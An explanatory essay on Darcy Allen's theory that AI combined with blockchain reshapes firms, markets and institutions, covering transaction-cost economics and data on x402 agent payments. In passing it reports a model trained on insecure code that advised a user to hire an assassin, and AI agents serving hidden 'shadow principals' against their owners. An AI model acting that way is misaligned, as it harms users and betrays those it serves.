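# Darcy W. E. Allen on AI and the evolution of economic and political institutions

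## Who is Darcy Allen, and what economics does he start from?

Darcy W. E. Allen is an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies how new technologies change the rules and organisations through which people deal with one another. With his RMIT colleagues Chris Berg and Jason Potts, he argues that artificial intelligence (AI) matters most in combination with other digital technologies, such as blockchain, a shared digital ledger that many computers keep under common rules and that has no single owner. They argue that this combination changes how people coordinate economic activity, and so what they leave to firms, markets and governments. They set out the theory in a short book, *Institutional Acceleration* (2025). Most of its vocabulary comes from older schools of economics, and its claims are hard to judge without knowing those schools.

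Allen took his bachelor's degree and doctorate at RMIT University, where he is now an associate professor. The university's profile, *Darcy Allen*, lists five books, more than 30 peer-reviewed articles and chapters, eight appearances as an expert witness before parliamentary inquiries, and dozens of submissions on matters from digital assets to red tape. He was deputy director of its Blockchain Innovation Hub from 2022 to 2024. Earlier, according to his profile at the International Center for Law & Economics, he was a research fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs and edited its magazine, the *IPA Review*. Policy Forum's *Darcy Allen* calls the institute a free-market think tank. He also co-edited a book on the costs of over-regulation in Australia. From 2024 to 2026 he sat on the board of the Digital Economy Council of Australia, an industry body called Blockchain Australia until June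 2024. When it changed its name, the council said its purpose was to advocate for the digital economy (Digital Economy Council of Australia, 2024). These ties are relevant when weighing Allen's policy advice, but the economics behind it mostly dates from before he was born and can be judged separately.

### Why there are firms at all

Allen starts from a puzzle that Ronald Coase raised in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists described an economy coordinated by prices, in which labour moves to the use where it earns more. Inside a firm, though, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. Coase asked why anyone sets up an organisation in which a manager coordinates production if prices do it so well.

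Coase argued that firms exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, for pay and within limits, to follow directions. This suits a buyer who knows he will need a service for years but cannot yet say exactly what he will want done. Coase also considered whether firms exist because some people like taking orders or giving them. He rejected the first explanation because the wish to be one's own master seems more common, and the second because bosses would then pay for the privilege, when most of them draw a salary.

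Economists now call these expenses transaction costs: the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal. Managing people is also costly because employees have their own interests and information, and the resulting losses and monitoring expenses are called agency costs. Coordination costs include both transaction costs in markets and management costs inside organisations. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market. Coase noted that the telephone lowers the cost of both contracting and managing, so it shrinks firms only if it lowers the cost of contracting more.

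That leaves open which transactions go where. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) conceded that the idea of transaction costs had earned a bad name, because an economist could always find one to explain anything after the fact. To explain the choice between ways of organising, a cost must differ between them, however large it is, and the theory must make predictions.

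Oliver Williamson predicted that the choice between markets and hierarchy depends on what he called asset specificity. Suppose a foundry buys tooling that only one carmaker can use. Before the purchase, either side could walk away with little loss, but afterwards each depends on the other. Their contract cannot cover every contingency, because people are boundedly rational (they mean to be rational but cannot foresee everything). When a large disturbance comes, either side may hold out for better terms, which Williamson called opportunism, and the two adapt late or badly. If both are under one management, a manager can settle the matter. The carmaker can simply buy standard bolts, because they don't create this dependence. Markets therefore work well for generic assets, and the advantage shifts towards hierarchy as mutual dependence grows.

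The theory had political implications from early on. In 1966–67 Williamson advised the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, which was challenging the restrictions that the bicycle maker Schwinn placed on its franchisees. He thought the restrictions might protect the integrity of the franchise system. The Supreme Court sided with the government, but effectively reversed itself a decade later. Economists in this tradition inherited the habit of looking for a cost-saving reason for a business practice before a monopolistic one, which disposes them to be wary of regulators.

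Douglass North, an economic historian, studied the law and custom that Coase and Williamson mostly held fixed. He defined institutions as the rules of the game, including formal rules such as statutes and informal ones such as norms of honest dealing. Organisations are the players, and they work to change the rules as well as playing under them. Institutions usually change slowly, and earlier choices constrain later ones. Bad rules can last for centuries, because the people with the power to change them often profit from keeping them. The RMIT economists use the word "institution" more loosely than North did, and count firms, markets and governments as institutions because each is built out of such rules.

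### Knowledge, discovery and selection

The Austrian school supplies a different starting point. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* set out the knowledge problem, which is that the knowledge an economy needs is dispersed among many people and nobody can gather it in one place. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises when a mine fails or a new use appears, and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing which happened. He later described competition as a discovery procedure, because no one knows which method is cheapest or what customers will want until rivals have tried.

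Israel Kirzner added the entrepreneur to this account. Kirzner's entrepreneur is alert to opportunities that others have missed, such as a good selling for less in one place than buyers would pay in another, and by acting on them brings people's plans closer together. Allen has also published in this vein. RMIT University's *Jason Potts* lists a 2021 article by Allen, Berg, Sinclair Davidson and Potts with the subtitle "An Austrian approach". In another article, *Governing the entrepreneurial discovery of blockchain applications*, Allen amends Kirzner's account. Early in the life of a technology there are few prices to be alert to, so entrepreneurs need other kinds of information. This information is scattered among other people, and they have to pool it before anyone can recognise an opportunity worth acting on. Following Williamson, Allen proposes that groups of entrepreneurs govern the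 sharing themselves, in hybrid arrangements between a market and a firm, because that keeps transaction costs down.

Evolutionary economists add a theory of change. In a 1982 book, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as bundles of routines, which are habitual ways of producing and deciding that persist much as genes do. Firms search for better routines when the old ones work poorly, and firms with profitable routines grow. Kurt Dopfer and Jason Potts later generalised this theory to rules of every kind. In their account, someone originates a rule, a population of people or firms adopts it, and the rule becomes an established practice. They see economic change as many such trajectories running at once.

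The selection step has a standard mathematical form, the replicator equation. Let *x* be the share of firms using some rule, *f* what the rule earns them, and *F* the average across all rules in use. Then

*dx/dt = x(f − F)*

A rule that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less dies out. If *x* is zero, it stays zero, so selection can only sort rules that somebody already uses. New rules have to come from outside the equation, through experiment, faulty imitation, or invention.

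These strands are partly compatible. The Mises Institute, an Austrian outlet, has called Williamson's picture of the firm "realistic and thoroughly Austrian". But an analyst following Williamson lists the possible arrangements, estimates the cost of each for a given transaction, and picks the cheapest. If Hayek is right, people learn those costs by competing, so an analyst cannot look them up beforehand. And if new arrangements keep appearing, today's cheapest may be a poor guide to what comes later. Evolution doesn't guarantee the cheapest outcome either. It favours whatever did better than the alternatives present at the time, under rules that, as North stressed, powerful people may have bent.

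The second kind of explanation is harder to test than the first. A cost comparison predicts that specialised assets will go with integrated firms, and economists can check whether they do. A claim that institutions will evolve into forms nobody has yet seen is much harder to prove wrong, so Williamson's complaint about explanations that fit everything after the fact applies more strongly to it.

### When a technology counts as an institution

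Economists usually think of technology as a way to get more output from the same inputs. A technology that does this across many industries, as electricity did, is called a general purpose technology. *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism* (Davidson, de Filippi and Potts, 2018) instead classes blockchain as an institutional technology, which changes how people coordinate rather than how they physically make goods. Allen did not co-write the paper, but his later work relies on this distinction.

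The argument begins with commerce's need for a ledger, an agreed record of who owns what and who has promised what. Strangers could trust a ledger only if somebody trustworthy kept it, which helped put governments and large corporations at the centre of modern economies. These keepers are expensive and can exploit their position. A blockchain uses cryptography and built-in financial incentives to get a network of computers to agree on the record without a keeper. It can also run smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. A group of people can then have something like property rights, money and contract enforcement without a state or company supplying them.

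Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that Bitcoin looked poor by the usual measure of a production technology, because it was slower than Visa and handled fewer payments. They argued that its value lay in letting people make payments without the corporate or government permission and monitoring that ordinary payments involve. They then added blockchains to Williamson's comparison of ways to govern transactions. They reasoned that if firms exist to control opportunism, and if public records and automatic execution make opportunism harder, some transactions can move outside the firm.

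They raised the obvious objection themselves, that firms are useful because contracts are incomplete, while a smart contract executes only what was written into it in advance. They replied that blockchains may take over the parts of a firm's business that people can specify fully and leave the rest in the firm, a much more modest role than rivaling the firm. They also conceded that if governance exists for reasons other than opportunism, blockchain may raise productivity without any institutional revolution. That condition matters because Coase's original explanation of the firm, which rests on the costs of finding prices and on contracts left open for an uncertain future, hardly mentions cheating.

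Davidson and colleagues took their boldest step when they moved from comparing institutions to considering how they evolve. Catalini and Gans, two economists who had studied how blockchain cuts the cost of verification, expected activity to shift from organisations towards markets. Davidson and colleagues replied that new kinds of institution might also emerge. Some existing business, such as the settlement of financial trades, would move onto blockchains, and new activity would appear that no firm, market or government had been able to organise cheaply enough. Their examples of new activity were Steem, a social media platform whose members vote on one another's rewards, and Backfeed, a system for peers to value each other's contributions. Both were experiments, and Davidson and colleagues said that either might fail.

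The category is wider than blockchain. In *What Diplomacy in the Ancient Near East Can Tell Us About Blockchain*, Berg (2017) gives the early example of the first civilisations' diplomatic protocol, which used a permanent record to help parties coordinate when they might not trust each other. Berg, Davidson and Potts, quoted in an Independent Institute review, state the general point that "the cost of trust is endogenous to the institutional technology". Williamson's foundry and carmaker choose an arrangement to suit their risk of being cheated, so an invention that changes the risk also changes which arrangement is best.

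Critics doubt that such costs go away. Lehdonvirta (2016), in *The blockchain paradox*, argued that the governance of the technology undermines its revolutionary promise, because somebody still has to make and amend the rules that the computers follow. Pesch and Ishmaev, in *Fictions and frictions*, described a cycle in which network technologies are presented as a way to eliminate transaction costs, become institutions themselves, and generate new transaction costs. Both objections imply that any assessment of a blockchain has to include the cost of governing the ledger along with the savings from using it, though neither shows that a blockchain is a bad choice for any given purpose.

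Allen joined this line of work with *Blockchain and the evolution of institutional technologies* (2020), published in *Research Policy*, a leading journal on innovation. The paper, written with Berg, Brendan Markey-Towler, Mikayla Novak and Jason Potts, applied the concept of institutional technologies to innovation policy. Innovation policy usually means public support for research, because private firms are thought to do too little of it. Institutional technologies complicate this because they may compete with the public bodies that provide the support. In *Blockchains and institutional competition in innovation systems* (2019), Markey-Towler treated national innovation systems as institutions that blockchain competes with. Berg, Davidson and Potts, in *Capitalism after Satoshi*, predicted that blockchain would cut out market intermediaries and flatten hierarchies, and so remove part of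 the case for twentieth-century policies meant to restrain market power, though this depends on hierarchies actually flattening.

In 2018 Davidson and colleagues tried to distinguish blockchain from general purpose technologies, and in a footnote they listed AI as one of these, beside 3D printing and gene editing. Allen later grouped generative AI with blockchain, quantum computing and low-orbit satellites in a talk in Jakarta, which the university reported in *We are on the cusp of a technology-driven 'supertransition'*. He said that combinations of these technologies offer "new ways to organise people and trade, not just physical things".

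## How does AI change the way institutions evolve, in Allen's account?

In *Institutional Acceleration*, Allen, Berg and Potts (2025) start from five technologies that are advancing together: AI, blockchain, quantum computing, cryptography and low-earth-orbit infrastructure, such as satellites that carry internet traffic. They think the large effects come from these technologies in combination, so they argue against studying them one at a time. They call the resulting economic change the supertransition.

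Allen and his coauthors call their theory of how AI changes institutional evolution "institutional acceleration". In this theory, combining AI with other technologies makes possible forms of coordination that none of them supports alone. Entrepreneurs try some of these forms, the successful ones spread, and the economy's mix of institutions changes. This brings more computation and knowledge into the economic system, which takes the argument back to Hayek. Each step depends on the one before it, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

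### From combinations to acceleration

Five technologies allow 26 combinations of two or more, and most are presumably useless. The book cites Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth, in which new ideas come from joining old ones. The possible pairings soon exceed anyone's capacity to develop them, so growth is limited by how many promising ideas people can make usable. If the same holds for institutions, a long list of possible arrangements changes little unless people have the resources to test them.

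The five technologies also relate to one another in different ways. Blockchains already consist largely of cryptography, so combining the two isn't new. Satellites let more people connect, but they don't change the terms on which people deal with one another. Quantum computing could work against the others, since a large enough quantum computer would break the digital signatures that most blockchains rely on.

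"Acceleration" can have a precise meaning here. It is a textbook consequence of the replicator equation that, if each rule's earnings stay fixed, average earnings *F* rise at a speed equal to the variance of earnings among the rules in use:

*dF/dt = Var(f)*

Allen's theory depends on variety speeding up selection. Suppose half the firms in a trade use a rule that earns 4 and half use one that earns 6, so the average is 5 and the variance is 1. If one firm in a hundred adopts a new combination that earns 10, the variance rises to about 1.24, and the average improves almost a quarter faster.

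But in the equation, a rule that earns 10 because someone subsidises it, or because its users can shut out rivals, spreads just as fast as one that earns 10 by saving people trouble. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) centres a rival framework on how a society can distribute resources under its present technology and under alternatives, so it covers who gains from a change as well as how much the change yields.

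### What AI adds

The other four technologies can carry, protect or process information, but somebody still has to decide what to do with it. AI can make some of those decisions. In his Jakarta address, as RMIT University reported it, Allen gave the example of "autonomous economic agents", which AI and blockchain together produce and which use cryptocurrencies and smart contracts to transact for their owners. An AI agent here is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and transactions for a person or organisation.

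Suppose a café owner wants 60 kilos of coffee beans by Friday for under $900. She gives an AI agent instructions, limits, and a digital wallet holding $900. The agent searches for roasters, asks for quotes, and weighs price against reputation. It then chooses a roaster and signs an instruction that moves the money into a smart contract. The contract pays the roaster when the courier's system reports delivery, and refunds the owner if Friday passes without a report.

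The smart contract can hold money and release it on a condition, but it can't judge which roaster is good or interpret "the same as last time". The agent can do both, but without a wallet it has to ask the owner to pay. Davidson and colleagues had worried that a smart contract executes only what people wrote into it in advance. An agent that can interpret a loosely worded request and write a new contract for each occasion eases that limit but doesn't remove it. If the beans arrive on time but stale, the contract still pays the roaster, and the owner needs a refund policy, an arbitrator or a court.

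AI may also lower transaction costs without blockchain. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) argued that AI is "collapsing" these costs. Combining AI with blockchain therefore has to achieve something more than AI does alone. The best evidence that it does comes from the long history of failed micropayments recounted in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies. People found it tiring to work out whether each article was worth a few cents. Cryptocurrencies made small payments cheaper, but micropayments still didn't catch on. An AI agent can make such decisions quickly, under a policy that its owner sets once. If the survey is right, making small payments cheaper was of little use until agents could make these decisions for people.

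The café example assumes the agent is loyal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or advertisers. If the agent favours roasters who pay its maker, the café owner saves on search costs but takes on an agency cost that she can't easily see.

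The same kind of delegation illustrates what "more computation and knowledge" means. *Hayek had one agent in mind*, an economist's blog post, describes a home system that charges the family's car and keeps the house comfortable for a lower bill. Few people would track the hourly price of electricity, but software can, so households that used to ignore price changes can respond to them, much as Hayek's manufacturers responded to the price of tin. The family then wonders, "What exactly did it do, and why?" The economy may use more knowledge while people understand less of what their own software is doing.

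### Does an AI agent need a blockchain?

Berg and Potts, writing with Davidson, made the strong claim in the subtitle of a 2023 paper, "Why generative AI needs blockchain". Jeremy Allaire, whose company Circle issues the cryptocurrency USDC, has made a similar case. Buteau, in *When do AI agents actually need blockchains*, found Allaire's conclusion plausible but argued that it has to be "earned function by function", which is a fair standard for Allen's theory too.

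The case for blockchain is strongest for very small payments. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the payment company Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus 30 cents. That comes to $1.75 on a $50 purchase, but about 300 times the price of a data lookup that sells for a tenth of a cent.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 in May 2025 to get around this. When an agent requests something from a website, the site returns a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A go-between called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network's fee. The payment is nearly always in USDC, which the company Circle pegs to the dollar, so agents that pay this way depend on Circle and the dollar even though the blockchain has no single owner.

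x402 is a success by the headline numbers. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, that gap had fallen to 18 minutes, and around 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days. Chainalysis took the repeat deposits as a sign that developers were funding continuing work.

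However, these figures don't show that agents were buying anything, because an operator's script can also spend money minutes after receiving it, and the operator can top up its wallet every month. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipients sent it, then grouped wallets with a common source of funds. In 21% of payments, wallets paid themselves or money circulated in a closed loop. In another 64%, money moved within a linked group of wallets. Only 15% went to someone outside any group that they could identify.

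Linked wallets don't prove fraud, because a company may hold wallets for many real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore gave a range for the independent trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount they could show had reached a service they could name. The upper figure is everything they couldn't prove was fictitious, including $7.4 million that moved only within linked groups.

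A payment to an outsider needn't come from an AI agent either, since anyone can write a script that uses x402. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. These sums are very small, though they may leave out agents that do a single job, because Hodge's tests treat a wallet that always pays the same price as a script.

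Sellers can also bill for small purchases together. A company that sells data by the lookup, for example, can open an ordinary customer account, count the lookups, and charge a card once a month, which spreads the 30-cent fee over thousands of lookups. Blockchain has an advantage mainly when the two sides have no account with each other and may never deal again, so the case for it depends on how much agents will trade with strangers.

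*A402* (2026), a proposal for a different payment system, gives another reason to use blockchain. A cryptographic key controls the money on it, so an agent can pay without a legal identity. But a developer usually funds the agent's wallet, and that developer could open an account. The proposal also lists x402's weaknesses: the network takes time to confirm payments, fees are still too high for the smallest purchases, and a public record exposes a company's dealings.

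Established payment companies are adapting to agents that make larger purchases. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on research Visa commissioned, concludes that cards suit purchases for people, such as flights, while stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar) suit tiny payments between programs. Visa has a stake in both, but its conclusion is consistent with the fees for each. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* described Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One as racing to build payment systems for agents. But Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reported that many shoppers still wanted to make the final click themselves.

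The two systems are also merging. Visa and Mastercard have joined the foundation that looks after x402, and a protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo settles payments on blockchains and in ordinary money. This supports Allen's view that technologies combine in unexpected ways, but weakens any claim that agents must leave the existing payment system.

There is much less evidence that agents use smart contracts to make agreements, the other half of Allen's example. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments were mostly plain transfers. Sellers could also offer a variable price, but the 11 addresses that advertised this had earned at most $1,041 in total. Neither card nor blockchain payments establish who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Visa says it could be the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant, and that clear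 precedents may not exist yet. A blockchain shows which key signed a payment, but a court would still have to decide who should bear the loss.

### More open, global and complex

Allen told his Jakarta audience that the coming digital economy would be "more open, global, and complex". He expected entrepreneurs to build global companies at much lower cost, while facing more competition and uncertainty. Lower coordination costs are a reason to expect this, because if a seller in Jakarta can find a buyer in Lima, agree terms and receive payment at almost no cost, more people can trade and make a living from narrower specialities.

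So far, x402 is open to anyone, but its use is highly concentrated. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services advertised on Base, but only 811 distinct recipients behind them, of which 249 had ever earned $10. One facilitator handled nearly 64% of the payments. Most payments ran from a cluster of wallets to a single hub, the largest hubs shared almost no customers, and recipients rarely bought from one another. This is far from an economy of specialised agents buying from each other, but it doesn't show that the trade was fake, because a network of ordinary shops and customers can have the same shape. The data also can't show whether trade became more global, because blockchain addresses aren't tied to countries.

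Other researchers are less sure where agents will lead. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, which fits Allen's prediction of complexity. But they distinguish between agent economies that people design and those that emerge on their own, and between those closely connected to the human economy and those kept separate. Openness would then depend partly on choices people have yet to make. Bodrozic and Adler (2021), who also study digital technologies as a cluster, see considerable uncertainty about the direction of the transformation.

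### What would count against the theory?

A theory that expects arrangements nobody has yet imagined can claim almost any novelty as support. The claim about combinations is easier to test. Let *V* be the value of trade between independent parties. If AI and blockchain reinforce each other, then

*V(both) − V(AI alone) > V(blockchain alone) − V(neither)*

In words, blockchain should add more to trade where there are capable agents than where there are none. For micropayments, the right-hand side, which is what blockchain adds without such agents, was close to zero, since cheap cryptocurrency payments didn't catch on by themselves. The left-hand side is harder to measure. It is the genuine trade that agents do when they can use blockchains, minus what they would have done anyway through cards and monthly bills. The x402 figures suggest that this difference is small.

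The theory would be seriously weakened if trade by AI agents became large and nearly all of it used cards, bank transfers and billed accounts under ordinary contracts. AI would then have changed the economy with blockchain playing little part. Allen could answer that competition from blockchain had pushed card companies to adapt, which is possible but would need evidence, such as card networks cutting their fees first where stablecoins were taking business from them.

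Ling and colleagues estimated that anyone could reproduce the whole count of x402 payments on Base for about $355,583 in network fees, which facilitators currently cover. Ending this subsidy would be another test. If payments to outside sellers then collapsed, the earlier growth would be weak evidence that the arrangement was better than its rivals.

Researchers could also measure the speed of institutional change by how long a new arrangement takes to go from first trial to ordinary use. If AI and blockchain spread widely over the next ten years but people still made contracts and settled disputes much as they do now, that would count against the claim that these technologies speed up institutional change.

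## Which firms, markets and political bodies does Allen expect to change?

Allen has made a definite claim about AI inside firms and a looser one about markets. His main works on political bodies are about blockchain, so readers can only infer from his general theory how AI would change them.

### Cheaper delegation inside the firm

Allen's claim about firms is the title of a 2023 working paper with Berg, Nataliya Ilyushina and Potts, *Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs*. Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) cites the paper for the point that a manager who delegates to AI instead of an employee should have no agency problem. Davidson calls this point trivial because machines are not opportunistic in Williamson's sense.

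The saving could come from giving a clerk's task to an AI system, or from keeping the clerk and using AI to check the work. Cheaper checking would change a firm's shape even if every clerk stayed. Suppose, in an example that isn't Allen's, that a firm has 900 workers and each boss can supervise ten people. The firm needs 90 supervisors, nine managers above them, and a chief executive, which makes 100 bosses. If AI lets each boss supervise 30 people, the firm needs only 30 supervisors and a chief executive, so it loses 69 bosses and a layer of management.

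Such a firm wouldn't necessarily grow. It could take on work that it used to leave to others, but its suppliers have become cheaper to run too. Davidson expects AI to make organisations less hierarchical, but says it isn't clear whether that means fewer hierarchies or smaller ones. He starts from Williamson's account of the firm, in which limited foresight leaves contracts incomplete, and argues that AI partly eases this limit. AI might even simulate many possible futures and write a contingency plan for each, so that two companies could agree in advance on matters they now leave to a common boss.

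But delegating to AI has its own costs. Davidson lists the effort of putting unspoken know-how into a form the machine can use, losses when conditions differ from those expected, and errors in the program. A firm saves only if these costs are lower than the agency costs of a human employee.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give a reason to doubt that the agency problem disappears. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour, but they can't specify the reward completely, just as a buyer can't write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what the system optimises. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and the model then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. No employee's self-interest was involved, but an employer would still have to watch such a system.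 The "shadow principals" that Stocker and Lehr describe, such as a developer or an advertiser, are another reason to watch it.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) finds that people also differ significantly in how well they can tell an AI agent what they want, a skill it calls "machine fluency". Two managers with the same software may therefore get quite different work out of it, and their firm may not know which of them gives better instructions.

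AI could even raise the agency costs of the employees who remain. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026) models a worker whose effort the employer can't write into a contract. AI makes effort less costly, but it lowers the cost of merely satisfactory work by more. A simple version with invented numbers shows why that matters. Hard work costs the worker *c* and always produces a good result. Coasting costs nothing and produces a good result with probability *q*. The employer sees only the result, and pays *w* if it is good and nothing otherwise. The worker makes the effort only if

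*w − c ≥ qw*, which means *w ≥ c/(1 − q)*

If *c* is 10 and *q* is 0.5, the employer has to pay 20. If AI cuts *c* to 6 but raises *q* to 0.8, because a chatbot's first draft usually passes, the employer has to pay 30 even though the effort is now easier for the worker. The employer may prefer to offer a worse job and accept coasting. AI reduces this agency cost only if its ability to tell careful work from a passable draft improves faster than its ability to produce passable drafts.

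Allen's own description of AI at work was less drastic than my firm with 31 bosses would suggest.

*Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (Allen, Berg and Lane, 2023), a submission to the state's parliament, describes "co-production", in which a person writes a prompt, judges the output and tries again. Allen, Berg and Lane expected AI to replace tasks more than whole jobs. They cited an experiment in which consultants using AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. They called generative AI a "bottom-up technology" because using it well takes local knowledge. That favours firms in which the people closest to the work direct the AI. The argument is weaker for the autonomous agents Allen later described in Jakarta, which need much less prompting.

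### Make or buy

Coase's comparison gives a simple rule for a firm that can either make a part or buy it. The firm makes the part when

*production cost + management cost < market price + transaction cost*

The numbers below illustrate the rule and are not Allen's.

| Situation | Make | Buy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 + 20 = 120 | 90 + 35 = 125 | Make |
| AI cuts the transaction cost to 15 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 90 + 15 = 105 | Buy |
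| AI also cuts the management cost to 4 | 100 + 4 = 104 | 90 + 15 = 105 | Make |

The supplier's price is 10 below the firm's own production cost, so the firm makes the part only while the transaction cost exceeds the management cost by more than 10. That difference starts at 15, so the firm makes the part. When it drops to −5, the firm buys the part instead. When it rises to 11, the firm makes the part again, even though both costs are now far lower than at the start. Whether falling costs move the firm toward making or buying depends on which cost falls more, as Coase saw with the telephone.

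Allen's two lines of work suggest opposite changes in what firms produce themselves and what they buy. The agency-cost paper concerns a cost that is high inside firms, and a fall in that cost favours producing in-house. Smart contracts lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, which favours buying from them. Allen and colleagues told the New South Wales inquiry that generative AI might reduce transaction costs and reorganise economic activity, but they didn't say whether firms would produce more in-house or buy more from outsiders.

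Other economists have been more willing than Allen to predict the direction of change, but they disagree about it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that AI agents could cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. On the blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling takes their argument to mean that activity will move from hierarchies towards markets.

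Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, reach a similar conclusion from the cost of connecting the components of a business. If every component needs its own link to every other, *n* components need *n(n − 1)/2* links, which is 45 for ten components and 4,950 for a hundred. If they all use one standard protocol, a hundred components need only a hundred connections. Klein and Wieczorek expect this to favour a competitive market of small specialists, joined by the protocol, with a personalised AI interface on top. Somebody still has to verify the work, and the cost of verification grows with the amount of work.

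Hadfield and Koh raise the opposite possibility, that AI could make firms larger. Firms' size is limited in large part because people communicate slowly and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. Their work also generates data that can improve them, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents, so the largest producer's agents may improve fastest. In a model Hadfield and Koh describe, falling organisational costs cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They add that large firms needn't have market power, and that market power needn't harm consumers.

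Davidson's paper describes a limit on how large firms could grow, taken from the Austrian economist Murray Rothbard. Rothbard argued that a firm can tell whether a department is profitable only by using prices from an outside market. A firm that absorbed every supplier of some part would no longer know what the part was worth. Davidson's historical example is General Motors, which centralised its information in the 1920s and discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it lacked reliable figures on sales of its own cars. Rothbard's argument rules out one firm that owns everything, but it allows for firms much larger than today's, provided that some outside trade survives at each stage of production.

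There is some evidence from an earlier technology, broadband, which reached French firms at different times in the 2000s. Research by Bergeaud and colleagues (2023), cited in Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, found that connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. The rule predicts this if broadband lowered transaction costs by more than management costs. But unlike broadband, AI can do some of the work of supervising staff and some of the staff's own work, so the French result may not apply to AI.

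Researchers could repeat the French comparison with firms that adopt AI agents at different dates. They would need data on purchases from outside suppliers as well as employment, because a firm that replaces clerks with software has fewer employees even if it buys nothing more from other firms. RMIT University lists Allen as a supervisor of a project from September 2026 on business investment in AI, quantum computing and blockchain. The project's stated focus is productivity growth rather than which activities firms keep in-house.

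### Markets full of agents

Allen has described the market for AI itself in the most detail. Allen and colleagues distinguished competition between the underlying models, between the general interfaces to them, and between applications built on them. In 2023, for instance, ChatGPT and Bing offered different products based on the same model. The group expected large closed models to coexist with a wide range of open-source ones, unless regulation favoured the closed ones.

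The theory implies that people in other markets will start trading things that used to be too much trouble to trade, such as local electricity. With the engineer David Chassin and the philosopher Brennan McDavid, Kiesling describes a system in which thermostats, car chargers and batteries bid for power according to their owners' preferences. Each device then responds to the resulting price.

Job markets could change in a similar way. Economists have long known a procedure for matching workers with employers, called deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until every applicant has a provisional place or has run out of choices. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The procedure needs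 long rankings, which few people have the patience to write. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could infer these rankings from what people say and do.

The rankings would have to be quite accurate, though. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang (2025) in which people send imperfect AI "clones" to search for a partner among an unlimited number of other clones. When enough characteristics matter, small errors add up, and a person does better by meeting just two people face to face.

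Easier search can also make a market worse for everyone. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that they pick worse candidates. Each applicant gains by sending more, but employers have to read them. In a simulation by Imas and Krishnan, reported by Knowledge Problem, welfare fell by 88% because of congestion when everyone used agents. A price mechanism recovered most of the gains, but the agents had not developed one on their own.

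That result bears directly on Allen's theory that better institutions emerge by trial and selection. It doesn't refute the theory, which relies on entrepreneurs to invent the new arrangements, because the simulation left entrepreneurs out. Shahidi and colleagues give a real case in which a company invented a new arrangement, which the simulated agents could not do. As AI agents visited more websites, the owners had to pay for the extra traffic, and Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, introduced a way to charge the agents for access.

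Even an uncongested market would have Hayek's knowledge problem. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin argue that AI agents move the problem into the relationship between the agent and its owner. People often don't know what they want until they see what they've got, so an owner can't give the agent a complete list of preferences. Once agents make searching and bargaining easy, the obstacles to trade are specifying what the agent should do, monitoring it, and settling who is liable. An agent saves the most effort when nobody has to watch it, but that is also when it can do the most harm unnoticed. Brunnermeier (2026) sees an asymmetry between agents, which can learn how people think, and people, who may be unable to anticipate the agents.

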